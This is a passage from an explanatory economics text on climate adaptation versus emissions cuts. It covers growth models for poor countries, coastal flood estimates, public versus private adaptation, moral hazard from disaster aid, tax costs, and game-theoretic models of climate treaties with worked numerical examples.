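If he was right, a government that cancels a wind farm subsidy will probably cut taxes or spend the money at home. Schelling's argument then helps a generous donor choose between two ways of helping, but it gives no reason to expect weaker climate policy to lead to more aid.

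Climate spending and development aid compete when they come out of the same budget. Tol (2007), in *Climate Policy Versus Development Aid*, complained that rich countries were paying for poor countries' adaptation, and for some emissions cuts, out of their general development budgets. He warned that this could do more harm than good. Moving a dollar from a vaccination programme to a solar farm has the opportunity cost that Schelling described.

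### Factories or flood defences?

A small, poor country's own emissions barely affect the climate, so its finance minister must choose between building more roads and factories and protecting the ones the country has. *Adaptation to climate change and economic growth in developing countries* (Millner and Dietz, 2014) presents a growth model of this choice.

Productive capital raises output but is vulnerable to warming, while adaptive capital is useful only because the climate is changing. One project can include both. If the best dam for today's climate is 8 metres high and a country builds one of 10 metres, the first 8 metres are productive capital and the last 2 are adaptive.

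Output (Y) in the model is:

Y = A K^γ L^(1−γ) × (1 + g)/(1 + g + f)

K is now productive capital alone. The term f is damage, which rises with warming, and g is the protection that adaptive capital provides. The last fraction equals 1/(1 + f/(1 + g)), so protection divides damage by 1 + g, as it does in AD-MERGE 2.0. If both kinds of capital are equally easy to build, the planner invests until the last dollar in each brings the same return after wear and tear. Millner and Dietz also make adaptive capital more expensive to build quickly, which gives the planner a reason to start early.

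The model's application to sub-Saharan Africa starts with only $0.50 of adaptive capital per person. In the best plan, adaptive capital grows about 3.5–5.5% a year faster than productive capital for the first fifty years. Even so, it never exceeds 1% of the economy, and productive capital is always more than 100 times as large.

In these results, a poor country should not rely on development alone, but nearly all its investment should still go to ordinary development. The adaptive share is small partly because Millner and Dietz count protection against today's storms and droughts as development. Many African countries lack that protection. Ethiopia, for instance, has 1% as much artificial water storage per person as North America.

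Zero adaptive capital could not have been optimal in the model, because the equations make the first dollar of it almost infinitely valuable. Millner and Dietz therefore also tried larger starting stocks, with which productive capital grows faster for the first fifty years. They consider a very small stock more realistic. If Zambia had completed every adaptation project it had proposed to the United Nations, it would have had about $1 of adaptive capital per person.

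### Growth before emissions cuts

Some commentators go further than Schelling's "may be". Bjørn Lomborg, founder of the Copenhagen Consensus Center, has long argued that governments would do more good by spending on health and development than on steep emissions cuts. Millner and Dietz cite his 2007 book *Cool It* as an example of the view that people can simply adapt away the effects of warming.

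Their results for sub-Saharan Africa contradict that view. People there gain more when the world moves from no climate policy to holding carbon dioxide at 1.5 times its preindustrial level than they do from the best possible adaptation. But this comparison leaves out the cost of the emissions cuts, since the rest of the world makes nearly all of them. It shows that Africans would gain a lot from emissions cuts, but Lomborg could still reply that the same money would help them more as aid.

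The result also depends on how quickly the returns to adaptive capital diminish. If they diminish slowly enough, small investments remove nearly all the damage and global emissions hardly affect Africa's welfare. Millner and Dietz say the available evidence does little to narrow down this rate, which may be the most important uncertainty in their model.

Another objection to the growth-first argument is that growth puts more property at risk. Richer people own more houses and factories, and many of these are near the coast. In Bangladesh, the shelters saved lives, but flood damage to property remains a major problem. Growth can also raise emissions. This matters little for sub-Saharan Africa, which produced less than 5% of the world's greenhouse gases when Millner and Dietz wrote, but it matters more for China, whose share of carbon dioxide emissions they put at about 22%. If every poor country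 grew rich by burning coal, their emissions would add to the warming that growth was supposed to help them withstand.

Some losses do not shrink as people become richer, and people may even mind them more. Sterner and Persson argued in 2008 that as ordinary goods become plentiful and nature becomes scarce, each remaining forest or reef gains value relative to those goods. Anthoff and Tol accept the logic but note that the study's numbers did not come from measured climate damage.

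### Does warming slow growth?

Growth is a less reliable defence if warming slows it. *The macroeconomic case for investing in climate adaptation* (Rising, Godfrey and colleagues, 2026), a review for the London School of Economics, combines nearly 300 studies. The table gives its central estimates for 2050 on a high-emissions path, with ranges in brackets. The loss estimates assume that people adapt no more than they do now.

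| | World | Low- and lower-middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Warming since preindustrial times (°C) | 2.5 (2.2–2.8) | 3.1 (2.5–3.8) |
| Loss of GDP per person (%) | 8 (3–15) | 12 (8–18) |
| Share of losses that adaptation prevents (%) | 14 (3–47) | 3 (2–17) |
| Benefit per dollar of adaptation ($) | 4 (3–6) | 5 (3–6) |

A 12% loss would slow growth without stopping it. Suppose a poor country's income would double between 2026 and 2050 in a stable climate, which takes growth of 2.9% a year. With 12% less income in 2050, it would still grow by 76%, or 2.4% a year. Growth would slow even less if part of the loss has already happened, and Rising and colleagues estimate that warming and sea-level rise have already made people in these countries 4–12% poorer. But they think their figures are probably too low, since most of the studies leave out floods and much of the damage from tropical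 cyclones.

Poorer countries lose more, but this is only weak evidence that low income makes people vulnerable, because these countries also warm more. Dividing the losses by the warming gives 3.9% of GDP per degree in poorer countries and 3.2% in the world as a whole. Many poor countries are already hot, which could explain the remaining gap.

The figures for adaptation support Schelling more directly. Adaptation prevents 3% of losses in poorer countries and 14% worldwide, though the ranges overlap widely. One would expect this gap if people need money and working institutions to protect themselves. Each dollar spent on adaptation brings at least as much benefit in poorer countries as elsewhere, which suggests that they have too few projects, rather than ineffective ones. Governments there need not wait for growth before building warning systems or flood defences. Rising and colleagues add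 that adaptation cannot replace cutting emissions, because it will probably stop being cost-effective beyond some level of warming.

### Can Africa outgrow its flood damage?

The coastal estimates that de Bruin, Everett and Cassidy prepared for AD-MERGE 2.0 look like a direct test of whether growth can outpace warming. The table shows annual coastal flood damage as a percentage of GDP under moderate emissions (RCP4.5) and high emissions (RCP8.5).

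| Region | RCP4.5, 2050 | RCP4.5, 2100 | RCP8.5, 2050 | RCP8.5, 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3.63 | 0.85 | 6.18 | 13.03 |
| Other Asia | 6.80 | 2.88 | 9.34 | 12.53 |
| Western Europe | 2.30 | 1.58 | 2.85 | 3.32 |

With moderate emissions, Africa's loss as a share of GDP falls by more than three quarters between 2050 and 2100, although de Bruin and colleagues expect damage in dollars to keep rising. Both can be true only if Africa's GDP grows more than fourfold over that period, or nearly 3% a year. These are gross damages, counted before any adaptation, so the falling percentage shows only that richer Africans could afford the losses more easily, not that they would protect themselves better.

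With high emissions, the loss doubles as a share of GDP, so damage grows about twice as much as the economy. Growth may protect Africa only if the world limits its emissions, but the sea levels behind these figures are too similar to explain the whole difference in losses. The median rise by 2050 is 26 cm with moderate emissions and 29 cm with high emissions, yet Africa's loss is 70% larger with high emissions. By 2100, the rise is 59 cm with moderate emissions and 79 cm with high emissions. Africa's loss is then 15 times as large with high emissions as with moderate emissions, while Western Europe's is about twice as large.

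One possible explanation is that the high-emissions path assumes slower growth in Africa. De Bruin and colleagues do not give the income paths in their account of the coastal estimates. If incomes differ, the 13% reflects poverty as well as higher seas, and part of the contrast would support Schelling. Another possibility is that some low-lying land floods only after the sea passes a certain height. To separate the effects, a modeller would have to run both emissions paths with the same incomes, then vary incomes with emissions fixed.

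River flood estimates can test the optimistic case, because the moderate-emissions figures for 2030 and 2050 use the same economic scenario. Between those years, the share of Africa's GDP that river floods affect annually rises from 1.03% to 1.44%, even though the economy is growing. In India it rises from 1.50% to 1.79%.

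## Who pays for adaptation, and who benefits?

In the models, a single planner chooses all adaptation, from sea walls to air conditioners. In reality, households, firms and governments make these choices, and each tends to count only its own costs and benefits. Economists often treat adaptation as a local private good and mitigation as a global public good. According to an IMF (2008) article, for example, private markets will probably carry out most adaptation, with some help from governments, such as better weather forecasts, while mitigation depends more on deliberate policy. If this is right, governments can concentrate on cutting emissions and leave most adaptation to the people who need it.

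### Local is not the same as private

A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if the supplier can keep out people who do not pay. Private goods, such as bread, are both rival and excludable, while public goods, such as street lighting, are neither. These categories do not depend on how far a good's benefits reach.

| Measure | Rival? | Excludable? | Who benefits |
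|---|---|---|---|
| Air conditioning at home | Yes | Yes | The household |
| Switching crops | Yes | Yes | The farm |
| Sea wall | No | No | Everyone behind it |
| Storm warning | No | Hardly | Everyone in the storm's path |
| Mosquito control | No | No | The district, and sometimes its neighbours |
| Crop research | No | Partly, through patents | Farmers in similar climates anywhere |
| Emissions cut | No | No | Everyone |

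Only the first two measures are local private goods. A sea wall is a local public good, and crop research can benefit farmers on other continents. Even in farming, a standard example of private adaptation, much of the work is public. Barrage (2015), in *Climate Change Adaptation vs. Mitigation*, cites a 2009 estimate of the cost of offsetting climate change's effects on nutrition. In that estimate, research and rural roads make up close to 60% of the optimal effort in 2050, and irrigation the rest.

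Suppose a $1 million wall would save each of a town's 1,000 households $1,500 in flood damage. The town would save $1.5 million in total, but no household would spend $1 million to save $1,500. Each would also prefer the others to pay, since the wall protects everyone behind it.

In AD-MERGE 2.0, stock adaptation is public, while Amirmoeini and colleagues describe flow adaptation as small, decentralised actions. Stock and flow only roughly match public and private, since a house on stilts is a stock that protects one family and mosquito spraying is a flow that protects a whole district. The model's regions are also much larger than the area any flood wall protects. Western Europe is one region, but a wall in Rotterdam does nothing for Lisbon, and no single government decides on protection for both cities.

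### Mendelsohn's division of labour

In *Efficient adaptation to climate change* (2000), the economist Robert Mendelsohn set out which adaptation governments can leave to markets. He calls adaptation private if the person who decides is the only one who benefits, and joint if each person's action affects what others gain. A thousand farmers who all switch crops are still adapting privately, because each farmer's gain depends only on that farmer's choice.

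People who pay the full cost of an adaptation measure and receive its full benefit will keep adapting until another dollar spent brings only a dollar of benefit. The planner follows the same rule, so Mendelsohn sees no need for a policy to make such people adapt. For example, as the climate warms, farmers at the southern edge of the wheat belt can switch to corn because it pays better.

For joint adaptation, the efficient rule adds up the benefits to everyone:

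b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ = c

Here c is the cost of a little more protection, and each b is what that protection is worth to one person. People who consider only themselves stop adding protection earlier, when their own b equals c.

Sea walls are an extreme case because water comes in at the lowest point. Suppose ten landowners each build the stretch of wall in front of their own land. Nine want a 3-metre wall, but the tenth has a house on higher ground and builds only 1 metre. The other nine then have no reason to build higher than 1 metre. This is less of a problem for disease control, which depends on everyone's total effort.

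A government could add up the benefits of a wall and choose its size and timing accordingly. In Mendelsohn's example, a town needs a $500,000 wall by 2030 and a $2 million wall by 2080. Building each one just before it is needed has a present value of only $148,000 at a 5% interest rate. He also reports that adaptation reduces estimated losses on US coasts from $6–12 billion to $0.1–0.6 billion, a cut of at least 90%, and losses on Indian farms from $3–4 billion to $1.4–2.4 billion. These estimates come from different studies and are only roughly comparable, but the largest saving, on the coasts, depends on walls that markets would probably not build.

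Mendelsohn doubts that governments will handle public adaptation well. Owners of seafront houses may demand a high wall immediately, especially if other taxpayers will pay for it. Owners further inland may oppose any wall, because without one they could end up with beachfront property. A small group that gains a lot from a project will also lobby harder than the many people who each lose a little. His argument therefore supports leaving private adaptation alone more than it supports trusting governments with public adaptation.

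### Where private choices go wrong

Mendelsohn accepts that private adaptation can fail too. He doubts that households can prepare well in advance, because they would have to predict their local climate, work out the likely harm and know which measures would help. He thinks few experts could do all this. Forecasts can help, but they are a public good, since one farmer's use of a forecast doesn't stop another from using it. According to Rising and colleagues, the British government supplies national climate projections and assesses climate risks every five years. It also requires large companies to disclose their climate-related financial risks.

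Mendelsohn's model assumes that people can pay for anything worth buying. Suppose a $500 pump would raise a farmer's income by $200 a year for five years. At an interest rate of 5%, those gains are worth $866 today, so the farmer should borrow and buy the pump. If the only lender charges 40%, the gains are worth only $407, so the farmer should not buy it. The farmer would need a cheaper loan to justify the purchase, and a better forecast would not change that.

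Adaptation can also harm other people. Suppose a riverside town spends $1 million on a wall that saves it $3 million in flood damage but pushes water onto a town downstream, which loses $2.5 million. The first town gains $2 million, but the two towns together lose $0.5 million. Mendelsohn gives the example of a forester who plants trees suited to a warmer climate and destroys the habitat of local wildlife. In such cases people adapt too much unless the government makes them take the harm into account.

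The reverse happens when adaptation helps the neighbours. A farmer who lets a field hold back floodwater protects houses downstream but loses the use of the land. Rising and colleagues report that British farm payments now support such measures.

### When disaster aid weakens protection

People have less reason to prevent damage if someone else will pay for it, a problem economists call moral hazard. In *Seawalls and Stilts*, Fried (2020) measures its effect on storm protection in the United States. In the model, households and firms decide how much to spend on adaptation capital, such as storm drains and wind-proof garage doors. Federal disaster aid covers 17% of storm damage, and a federal subsidy pays for about 8% of investment in protection.

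| | No aid or subsidy | Aid only | Aid and subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation capital (% of all capital) | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Storm damage (% of output) | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Share of damage to owner-occupied homes that insurance covers (%) | 67 | 58 | 57 |

Aid alone reduces adaptation capital by about 5% and adds $3.2 billion a year to storm damage, equal to about 40% of the $7.7 billion a year that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) pays in storm aid. The subsidy more than offsets the lost protection, but homeowners still buy less insurance than they would without aid.

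Homeowners and firms probably respond differently, however. Fried's figures imply that aid covers roughly a tenth of homeowners' losses but a quarter of firms' losses. Firms receive the same subsidy as homeowners, but because aid covers more of their losses, they probably still protect themselves less than they would with neither aid nor the subsidy. The national result mostly reflects homeowners' choices because they hold about four fifths of the adaptation capital. "Firms" in the model also represent local governments that own roads and utilities.

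Aid and subsidies also move money from low-risk regions to high-risk ones. Households in low-risk regions get back 23% of the taxes they pay for these programmes, while those in high-risk regions get back 205%. Within each region, people who can barely afford to own a home put their money into the house itself, so they have 27% less protection, relative to the value of the house, than owners of slightly larger homes.

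Fried assumes that households and firms choose all adaptation capital and face no coordination problems. The results therefore show how aid affects incentives, but not how many sea walls go unbuilt because neighbours cannot agree on them. Fried cites other research that finds similar effects elsewhere. Subsidised crop-yield guarantees weaken American farmers' incentive to adapt to extreme heat, and countries that expect foreign disaster aid invest less in preparing for disasters.

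Private protection is still useful. In the published version of the paper, Fried (2022) finds that adaptation reduces the extra storm damage from climate change by about a third. The saving is 11% after subtracting the cost of the protection, according to Arizona State University's *Adaptation could reduce damage from climate-driven storms by a third* (2021). If both percentages refer to the same total, each dollar of protection prevents about $1.50 of damage, a little less than the $1.73 in AD-WITCH.

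### Paying for sea walls with taxes

Governments have to pay for public adaptation with taxes, and most taxes cost people more than the money they raise. A tax on wages, for example, leads some people to work less. Lint Barrage, who later wrote the DICE-2023 paper with Nordhaus, uses an average estimate of $1.50 in total cost for each dollar of revenue. Her preliminary 2015 draft adds such taxes to a climate-economy model with adaptation costs based on AD-DICE.

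Barrage finds that the extra cost of taxes should limit public adaptation that people value directly, but not adaptation that protects output. Suppose a wall around a port costs $10 million and prevents $12 million in lost output. The government should build it, because the higher output covers the cost and also brings in more tax. (For long-lasting defences, this holds only if the government does not tax income from capital.) Suppose restoring a beach also costs $10 million and is worth $12 million to visitors, but adds nothing to output. If raising the money costs people $15 million, the government should not restore the beach. By this reasoning, a government that relies on costly taxes should do less to protect wildlife and ancient monuments than their value to people would otherwise justify.

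Barrage then calculates what the world loses if it has no carbon price until 2115 and relies on adaptation instead. The loss depends on which taxes the government uses.

| How the government raises revenue | Loss from having no carbon price ($ trillion, 2005 prices) |
|---|---|
| Taxes that distort nothing | 21.7 |
| Best mix of ordinary taxes | 23.6 |
| Labour taxes adjust | 22.7 |
| Capital taxes adjust | 54.6 |

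Barrage concludes that the cost of relying only on adaptation may more than double once taxes are included. This conclusion depends entirely on the last row, where a government with a carbon price can use the revenue to cut taxes on capital, so part of the $54.6 trillion is probably the benefit of a better tax system. In the other rows, costly taxes appear to add less than 10% to the loss.

In Barrage's model, costly taxes lead the planner to cut emissions slightly less and adapt slightly more, because a carbon tax makes the harm from other taxes worse. *Mitigation or adaptation to climate change* points out that carbon revenue also shrinks as emissions fall. A sea wall still needs maintenance after that revenue has fallen.

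A later paper, *The Fiscal Costs of Climate Change* (Barrage 2020), also counts how warming affects the cost of existing public services, such as disaster assistance. Including these costs and public adaptation raises the benefits of efficient climate policy by up to 30%. Voters may not choose the efficient policy, however. *The Political Economy of Mitigation and Adaptation* models how majority voting distorts both policies when mitigation raises revenue and adaptation costs taxpayers money.

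### Can anyone carry out the planner's split?

We can use the AD-DICE equations to gauge roughly which of these problems matters most. If every dollar of adaptation cost $1.50 because of taxes, the best protection level at 4 °C would fall from 0.48 to 0.41. An emissions cut that prevents a dollar of gross damages would then save people 59 cents instead of 52. This calculation overstates the effect, since people pay for much adaptation themselves and Barrage's extra cost does not apply to every public project.

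Missing public defences could matter much more. Suppose sea walls, warnings and disease control would provide half of the protection at 4 °C. If nobody supplies them and households do no more than before, the same emissions cut saves 76 cents, close to the 80 cents it saves when weak institutions hold P at 0.2.

Subsidies, lobbying and disregard for neighbours can also lead to too much of some kinds of adaptation, even while a country has too little overall. The total adaptation budget is therefore a poor guide to whether the money is going to the right measures.

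Markets alone will not produce the planner's split between mitigation and adaptation, and governments have reasons to miss it too, apart from the question of whether other countries will cut emissions. A finance ministry that takes its emissions target from a model that includes optimal adaptation is also assuming that someone will fund the flood defences, warnings and crop research.

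## Does the ability to adapt make countries cut emissions less?

A country pays the full cost of cutting its emissions but shares the benefit with the whole world, whereas it keeps most of the benefit of its own sea walls. A government that cares only about its own people therefore cuts too little, and the ability to adapt gives it a reason to cut even less. Economists study this problem with game theory, where each country's best choice depends on what the others do. In most of their models, adaptation weakens the incentive to cut, but in some of them one country's cuts also encourage others to cut more.

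### A two-country example

Suppose two identical countries would together emit 5 units of greenhouse gases. Each chooses an emissions cut, q, and a protection level, P, to minimise its own costs:

0.1E(1 − P) + P²/2 + 0.05q²

E is what the two countries still emit after their cuts, so E = 5 − q₁ − q₂. The three terms are residual damages, the cost of adaptation and the cost of the country's own emissions cut. If costs are in hundreds of billions of dollars, each unit of emissions does $10 billion of gross damage to each country.

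Without adaptation, a country acting alone cuts 1 unit, because cutting slightly more would cost it as much as it saved, $10 billion a unit. It ignores the $10 billion a unit that the other country would also save. Countries that cooperate count both savings, so each cuts 2 units.

With adaptation, a country acting alone does best when its protection is P = 0.1E and its emissions cut is q = 1 − P. It therefore adapts more when emissions, E, are higher, and cuts less when it is better protected. Substituting E = 5 − 2q gives q = 0.5 + 0.2q, so each country cuts 0.625. If the countries cooperate, the second condition becomes q = 2(1 − P), and each cuts about 1.67.

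| | Cut by each country | World emissions | Protection level | Cost to each country ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation, acting alone | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 35.0 |
| No adaptation, cooperating | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 30.0 |
| Adaptation, acting alone | 0.625 | 3.75 | 0.375 | 32.4 |
| Adaptation, cooperating | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.17 | 29.2 |

Adaptation leaves both countries better off, but when they act alone, they fall further short of the cooperative emissions cut, making only three eighths of it instead of half. Cooperation also becomes less valuable, saving each country about $3 billion instead of $5 billion.

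A two-country example probably exaggerates how much adaptation reduces emission cuts. In a world of a hundred equal countries, each would receive 1% of the benefit of its own cuts and would cut very little with or without adaptation. When Bosello and colleagues had each region in AD-WITCH act alone, emissions stayed almost at the no-policy level, so there were few cuts for adaptation to replace.

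### Why one country's cut can encourage another's

Now suppose one country cuts a unit more, perhaps because it has elected a greener government. World emissions fall, so the other country needs less adaptation and lowers its protection level. Each remaining unit of emissions then does it more harm, which makes its own cuts more valuable. Its best cut is:

q₁ = 1 − 0.1(5 − q₁ − q₂), or q₁ = 0.56 + 0.11q₂

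It therefore cuts about 0.11 units more, and world emissions fall by 1.11 units instead of 1.

Economists usually expect the opposite, that when one country cuts emissions, others emit more. They call this carbon leakage. It can happen because factories move abroad or fuel becomes cheaper, but these games leave out both causes. In the games, leakage happens because damages rise faster than emissions. One country's cut makes each remaining unit of emissions less harmful, so other countries have less reason to cut.

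The example has no leakage of this kind because its gross damages rise in a straight line. Suppose they are 0.025E² instead of 0.1E. Without adaptation, each unit that one country cuts then leads the other to cut a third of a unit less. Adaptation reduces this leakage to about 0.18 units, but it still lowers each country's cuts from 1.25 to 1.12 units.

Ebert and Welsch (2011), in *Optimal response functions in global pollution problems can be upward-sloping*, worked out when the response changes direction. In the notation used here, a country's extra cut when others cut one unit more is:

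−υ/(υ + k), with υ = D_EE − (D_EP)²/(D_PP + C_PP)

Here k measures how quickly the marginal cost of the country's own cuts rises. D is residual damages, C is the cost of adaptation, and the subscripts mark second derivatives. D_EE measures how much faster damages rise as emissions grow, and the fraction measures how far changes in adaptation offset this. Ebert and Welsch call υ "vulnerability", although it describes the curvature of a country's damages after it has adapted, not their size. In the straight-line example, υ is 0 − 0.1²/1 = −0.01 and k is 0.1, which gives the response of 0.11.

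A negative υ requires either a nearly linear gross damage function or adaptation that responds strongly to emissions. In *Adaptation and mitigation strategies against climate change*, a survey of these games, Breton and Sbragia (2025) warn that this may be rare in practice.

If warming rises in proportion to emissions, the damage curves from earlier sections offer a rough check on the sign of υ. In AD-DICE, the harm from an extra degree still grows with warming after people adapt, so υ is positive and there is leakage. Between 2.3 °C and 4 °C, adaptation removes about two thirds of the curvature that causes leakage, but it doesn't reverse the response.

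AD-MERGE 2.0 probably implies the reverse for some regions. In its equation for Africa, an extra degree adds gross damages of 5.2% of output when warming is already 1 °C and 5.4% when it is 2 °C. If Africans avoid even a slightly larger share of damages by adapting at 2 °C than at 1 °C, the harm from an extra degree falls as the world warms, and υ is negative. So economists who disagree about how damages rise with temperature can also disagree about whether one country's emission cuts encourage or discourage cuts by others.

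### Building the wall first

Countries might also adapt in order to influence each other. A country that has already built high sea walls has less reason to cut emissions, and if its neighbours know this, they may cut more to make up for it.

Zehaie (2009), in *The Timing and Strategic Role of Self-Protection*, analysed this possibility with two countries. In his model, damage depends on emissions minus adaptation, so adaptation works like an emissions cut that helps only the country making it. Suppose each country's costs are:

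0.025(E − a)² + 0.05a² + 0.05q²

Here a is adaptation, measured in units of emissions. If the countries choose adaptation and emissions cuts at the same time, each adapts by 1 unit, cuts 1 unit and pays $20.0 billion. If they adapt first, each extra unit of adaptation lowers a country's own later cut by 0.375 units and raises the other country's by 0.125. Each country therefore adapts more, to shift some of the cutting onto the other. As a result, each adapts by 1.10 units, cuts 0.98 and pays $20.3 billion, which is $0.3 billion more than when they choose both at once.

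Zehaie finds no such effect when countries adapt after setting emissions or at the same time. The effect is strongest when countries have agreed to cooperate on emissions but not on adaptation. They then expect to make large and expensive cuts, so each has more to save by building defences beforehand. Breton and Sbragia report finding, in their 2017 extension to larger groups, that world welfare is lower whenever countries can use adaptation this way.

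Bayramoglu, Finus and Jacques (2016), in *Climate Agreements in a Mitigation-Adaptation Game*, leave this case out, saying it does not fit the history of climate policy, in which mitigation came first. But governments will keep revising their emissions targets during the life of a sea wall, so Zehaie's order is realistic for stock adaptation, though less so for air conditioning. The effect he finds also depends on curved damages. In the straight-line example, one country's wall does not change the value of the other's cuts, so building it early brings no strategic advantage.

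Voters may also strategically elect a government less green than they are, because this commits their country to smaller emissions cuts and pushes other countries to do more. Heuson (2013) argues in *Self-protection as a limit to strategic delegation* that the option of self-protection limits this incentive.

### Does it pay to cut first?

If other countries respond to emissions cuts by cutting more themselves, a country might gain by going first. In the straight-line example, suppose one country commits to its cut before the other decides. It cuts 0.70 units instead of 0.625, and the other country responds by cutting 0.63. The leader saves only about $30 million by going first, while the follower saves about $500 million.

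Eisenack and Kähler (2016), in *Adaptation to climate change can support unilateral emission reductions*, study a more general version in which two countries also choose whether to lead. According to the survey, they find that if υ is positive in one country and negative in the other, the country with positive υ leads in emissions, adaptation or both. Both countries are then better off, emit less and spend less on adaptation than if neither led. If υ is positive in both countries, neither leads and the usual outcome remains. Unilateral action is therefore worthwhile only if the follower's damages have the unusual shape that Ebert and Welsch describe.

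### Do treaties become larger?

There is no world government to force countries to cut emissions, so a climate treaty has to be stable, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Standard models without adaptation predict treaties with very few members, often two or three, unless members can commit to their cuts before outsiders choose theirs.

Extending the straight-line example without adaptation to many countries shows why. Each member of a treaty cuts as many units as the treaty has members, because it counts the damage to all of them. A country that leaves a treaty of four cuts 1 unit instead of 4, which saves it $75 billion. The three remaining members each cut one unit less, so world emissions rise by 6 units in total. This does the departing country $60 billion more damage, which is less than it saves, so it gains by leaving. In a treaty of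 three, the saving and the extra damage are both $40 billion, so no country gains by leaving.

Bayramoglu and colleagues show how adaptation could make treaties larger. If outsiders cut emissions more when members do, a country that leaves also causes outsiders to cut less, so it loses more by leaving. According to Breton and Sbragia, a treaty that includes every country can be stable in this model if υ is sufficiently negative. If υ is positive, stable treaties have at most two members. In the journal version, Bayramoglu and colleagues (2018) conclude that the fear of adaptation weakening the incentive to cut "may be unwarranted".

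This conclusion is too optimistic as a guide to policy. According to the survey, *An Adaptation-Mitigation Game* (Borrero and Rubio, 2021) finds in a related model that, with 100 countries, a treaty covering everyone's emissions is stable only if adaptation can remove more than 99.95% of damages. If adaptation is less effective, the stable treaty has three members. In AD-DICE, the best protection level is only 48% at 4 °C.

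A large treaty might also achieve little. In a 2021 paper described in the survey, Finus, Furini and Rohrer tried many combinations of costs and damages. When υ was negative and more adaptation meant fewer emissions cuts, a treaty including every country was stable only if the gains from cooperation were small. When the gains would have been large, only three countries joined.

*Dikes versus Windmills* (Barrett 2021) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which countries first choose whether to cut emissions and then whether to adapt. Allowing adaptation never reduces the number of countries in a stable treaty, and sometimes increases it.

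This is not necessarily good news. Suppose, as a simplified example, that there are ten countries, and a cut costs the country that makes it $10 billion and saves every country $3 billion. With three members, each cut would save the members only $9 billion in total, less than it costs, so a treaty needs four members to be worthwhile. If adaptation halves the benefit of a cut to $1.5 billion per country, a treaty needs seven. Both treaties are stable because they would collapse if any member left. But the world's net gain falls from $80 billion with the treaty of four to $35 billion with the treaty of seven.

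A more promising idea is to include adaptation in the treaty. Countries that build defences before setting emissions could agree on the defences, the emissions cuts or both. The table gives the survey's figures for the number of countries in a stable treaty in three such models. "Breton and Sbragia" refers to their 2019 paper, and "Rohrer and Rubio" to *The strategic role of adaptation in international environmental agreements* (2024).

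| Model | Treaty on emissions only | Treaty on adaptation only | Treaty on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breton and Sbragia | at most 2 | up to all | up to all |
| Borrero and Rubio, realistic adaptation | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Rohrer and Rubio | 2 | at most 3 | all |

The three models differ mainly in how adaptation reduces damages. Breton and Sbragia subtract adaptation from emissions, as Zehaie does. Rohrer and Rubio let adaptation remove a share of damages, which rise faster than emissions. This is the closest of the three to AD-DICE, although the cost curves differ. Borrero and Rubio also let adaptation remove a share of damages, but in their model damages rise linearly with emissions.

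Two of the three models support treaties that cover both adaptation and emissions. In Breton and Sbragia's model, these treaties are largest when damages are high and they are most needed. But once countries have built the agreed defences, they may gain by abandoning the agreed emissions cuts. Breton and Sbragia acknowledge this weakness in their combined treaty, but find that the outcome after such a defection is still better than under a treaty on adaptation alone.

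All these models assume identical countries, and most have only a few stages. They also leave out trade penalties and other ways to reward members or punish those who leave. Their treaty sizes therefore show which assumptions help or hinder cooperation, but do not predict how many countries will sign a real agreement.

### What people do in experiments

Economists have also tested the choice between mitigation and adaptation with volunteers playing for money. In a one-round game, players could contribute to mitigation, which lowered the chance of a disaster for the whole group, or pay to protect only themselves. The size of the possible disaster varied between groups but did not significantly affect how much they mitigated. Trust in the other players seemed to matter more.

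In a repeated game, players could pledge contributions to mitigation. Larger pledges were associated with larger contributions throughout the game, but players pledged less over time, and the average effect of allowing pledges disappeared.

Players in such games generally cooperate more than purely self-interested players would, so the treaty models may underestimate how much people cooperate. But governments might behave differently, because they answer to voters and face much larger costs. The games also do not show whether a country cuts emissions more when another country does, as the most optimistic treaty results assume.

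### Unequal ability to adapt

Rich countries can usually adapt more easily than poor ones. Suppose only one of the two countries in the straight-line example can adapt. That country cuts 0.67 units and pays $30.0 billion, $5 billion less than if neither could adapt. The other still cuts 1 unit but pays $38.3 billion, $3.3 billion more than if neither could adapt, because the country that can adapt emits more.

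In *Adaptation and Mitigation in Global Pollution Problems*, Ebert and Welsch find a similar problem in a more general two-country model. When one country becomes better at adapting, world welfare is certain to improve only if the countries cooperate.

A country's income can also affect how it divides spending between cutting emissions and adapting. In *To mitigate or to adapt* (Buob and Stephan, 2011), countries first choose their emissions cuts and later choose how much to adapt, and spending on either can fully replace spending on the other at a fixed rate. If global emissions cuts also make adaptation cheaper, rich regions do both, while poor regions only cut emissions. This is an odd prediction for today's poorest countries, whose emissions are small and whose people already need protection from floods and heat. The model treats the damage in its first period as fixed, so poor regions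 in it cannot reduce the harm they already face.

These incentives could change further if emissions make a disaster more likely. Elgersma (2024), in *Mitigation, Adaptation and Cooperation in Response to Climate Disaster*, finds that when countries act alone, being able to reduce a disaster's impact can affect how much they do to prevent it, in contrast to when they cooperate.

### Can adaptation aid buy emissions cuts?

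If a rich country pays for a poor country's sea walls to persuade it to cut emissions, the straight-line example suggests that the conditions attached to the money matter more than the money itself. Suppose the rich country can supply the engineers and institutions that the poor country needs in order to adapt. The table leaves out the cost of this help.

| | Rich country's cut | Poor country's cut | Cost to rich country ($bn) | Cost to poor country ($bn) |
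|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.67 | 1.00 | 30.0 | 38.3 |
| Aid without conditions | 0.625 | 0.625 | 32.4 | 32.4 |
| Aid if the poor country cuts 1.5 | 0.72 | 1.50 | 26.5 | 35.2 |

Aid without conditions helps the poor country but costs the donor $2.4 billion. The poor country cuts emissions less once it can protect itself, so the donor suffers more damage and spends more on adaptation. A donor might still give the aid out of generosity or a sense of responsibility for past emissions. If the poor country agrees to cut 1.5 units of emissions in return, both countries gain. The donor saves $3.5 billion, so it comes out ahead as long as the aid costs less than that.

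Such an agreement is hard to enforce because, once the poor country has its defences, the emissions cut that serves it best is only about 0.7 units. The donor can reduce the risk that the country cuts less than it agreed to by paying in stages, or by funding projects that need continued support. It can also choose adaptation projects that lower emissions directly, such as efficient cooling.

*Global Climate Change and the Funding of Adaptation* (Buob and Stephan, 2008) also studies incentives, asking whether rich countries would want to fund adaptation if each country acts in its own interest. Winkler (2023) analyses one country's investment in another's adaptation, and argues that the results matter for how the Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries, should choose between projects.

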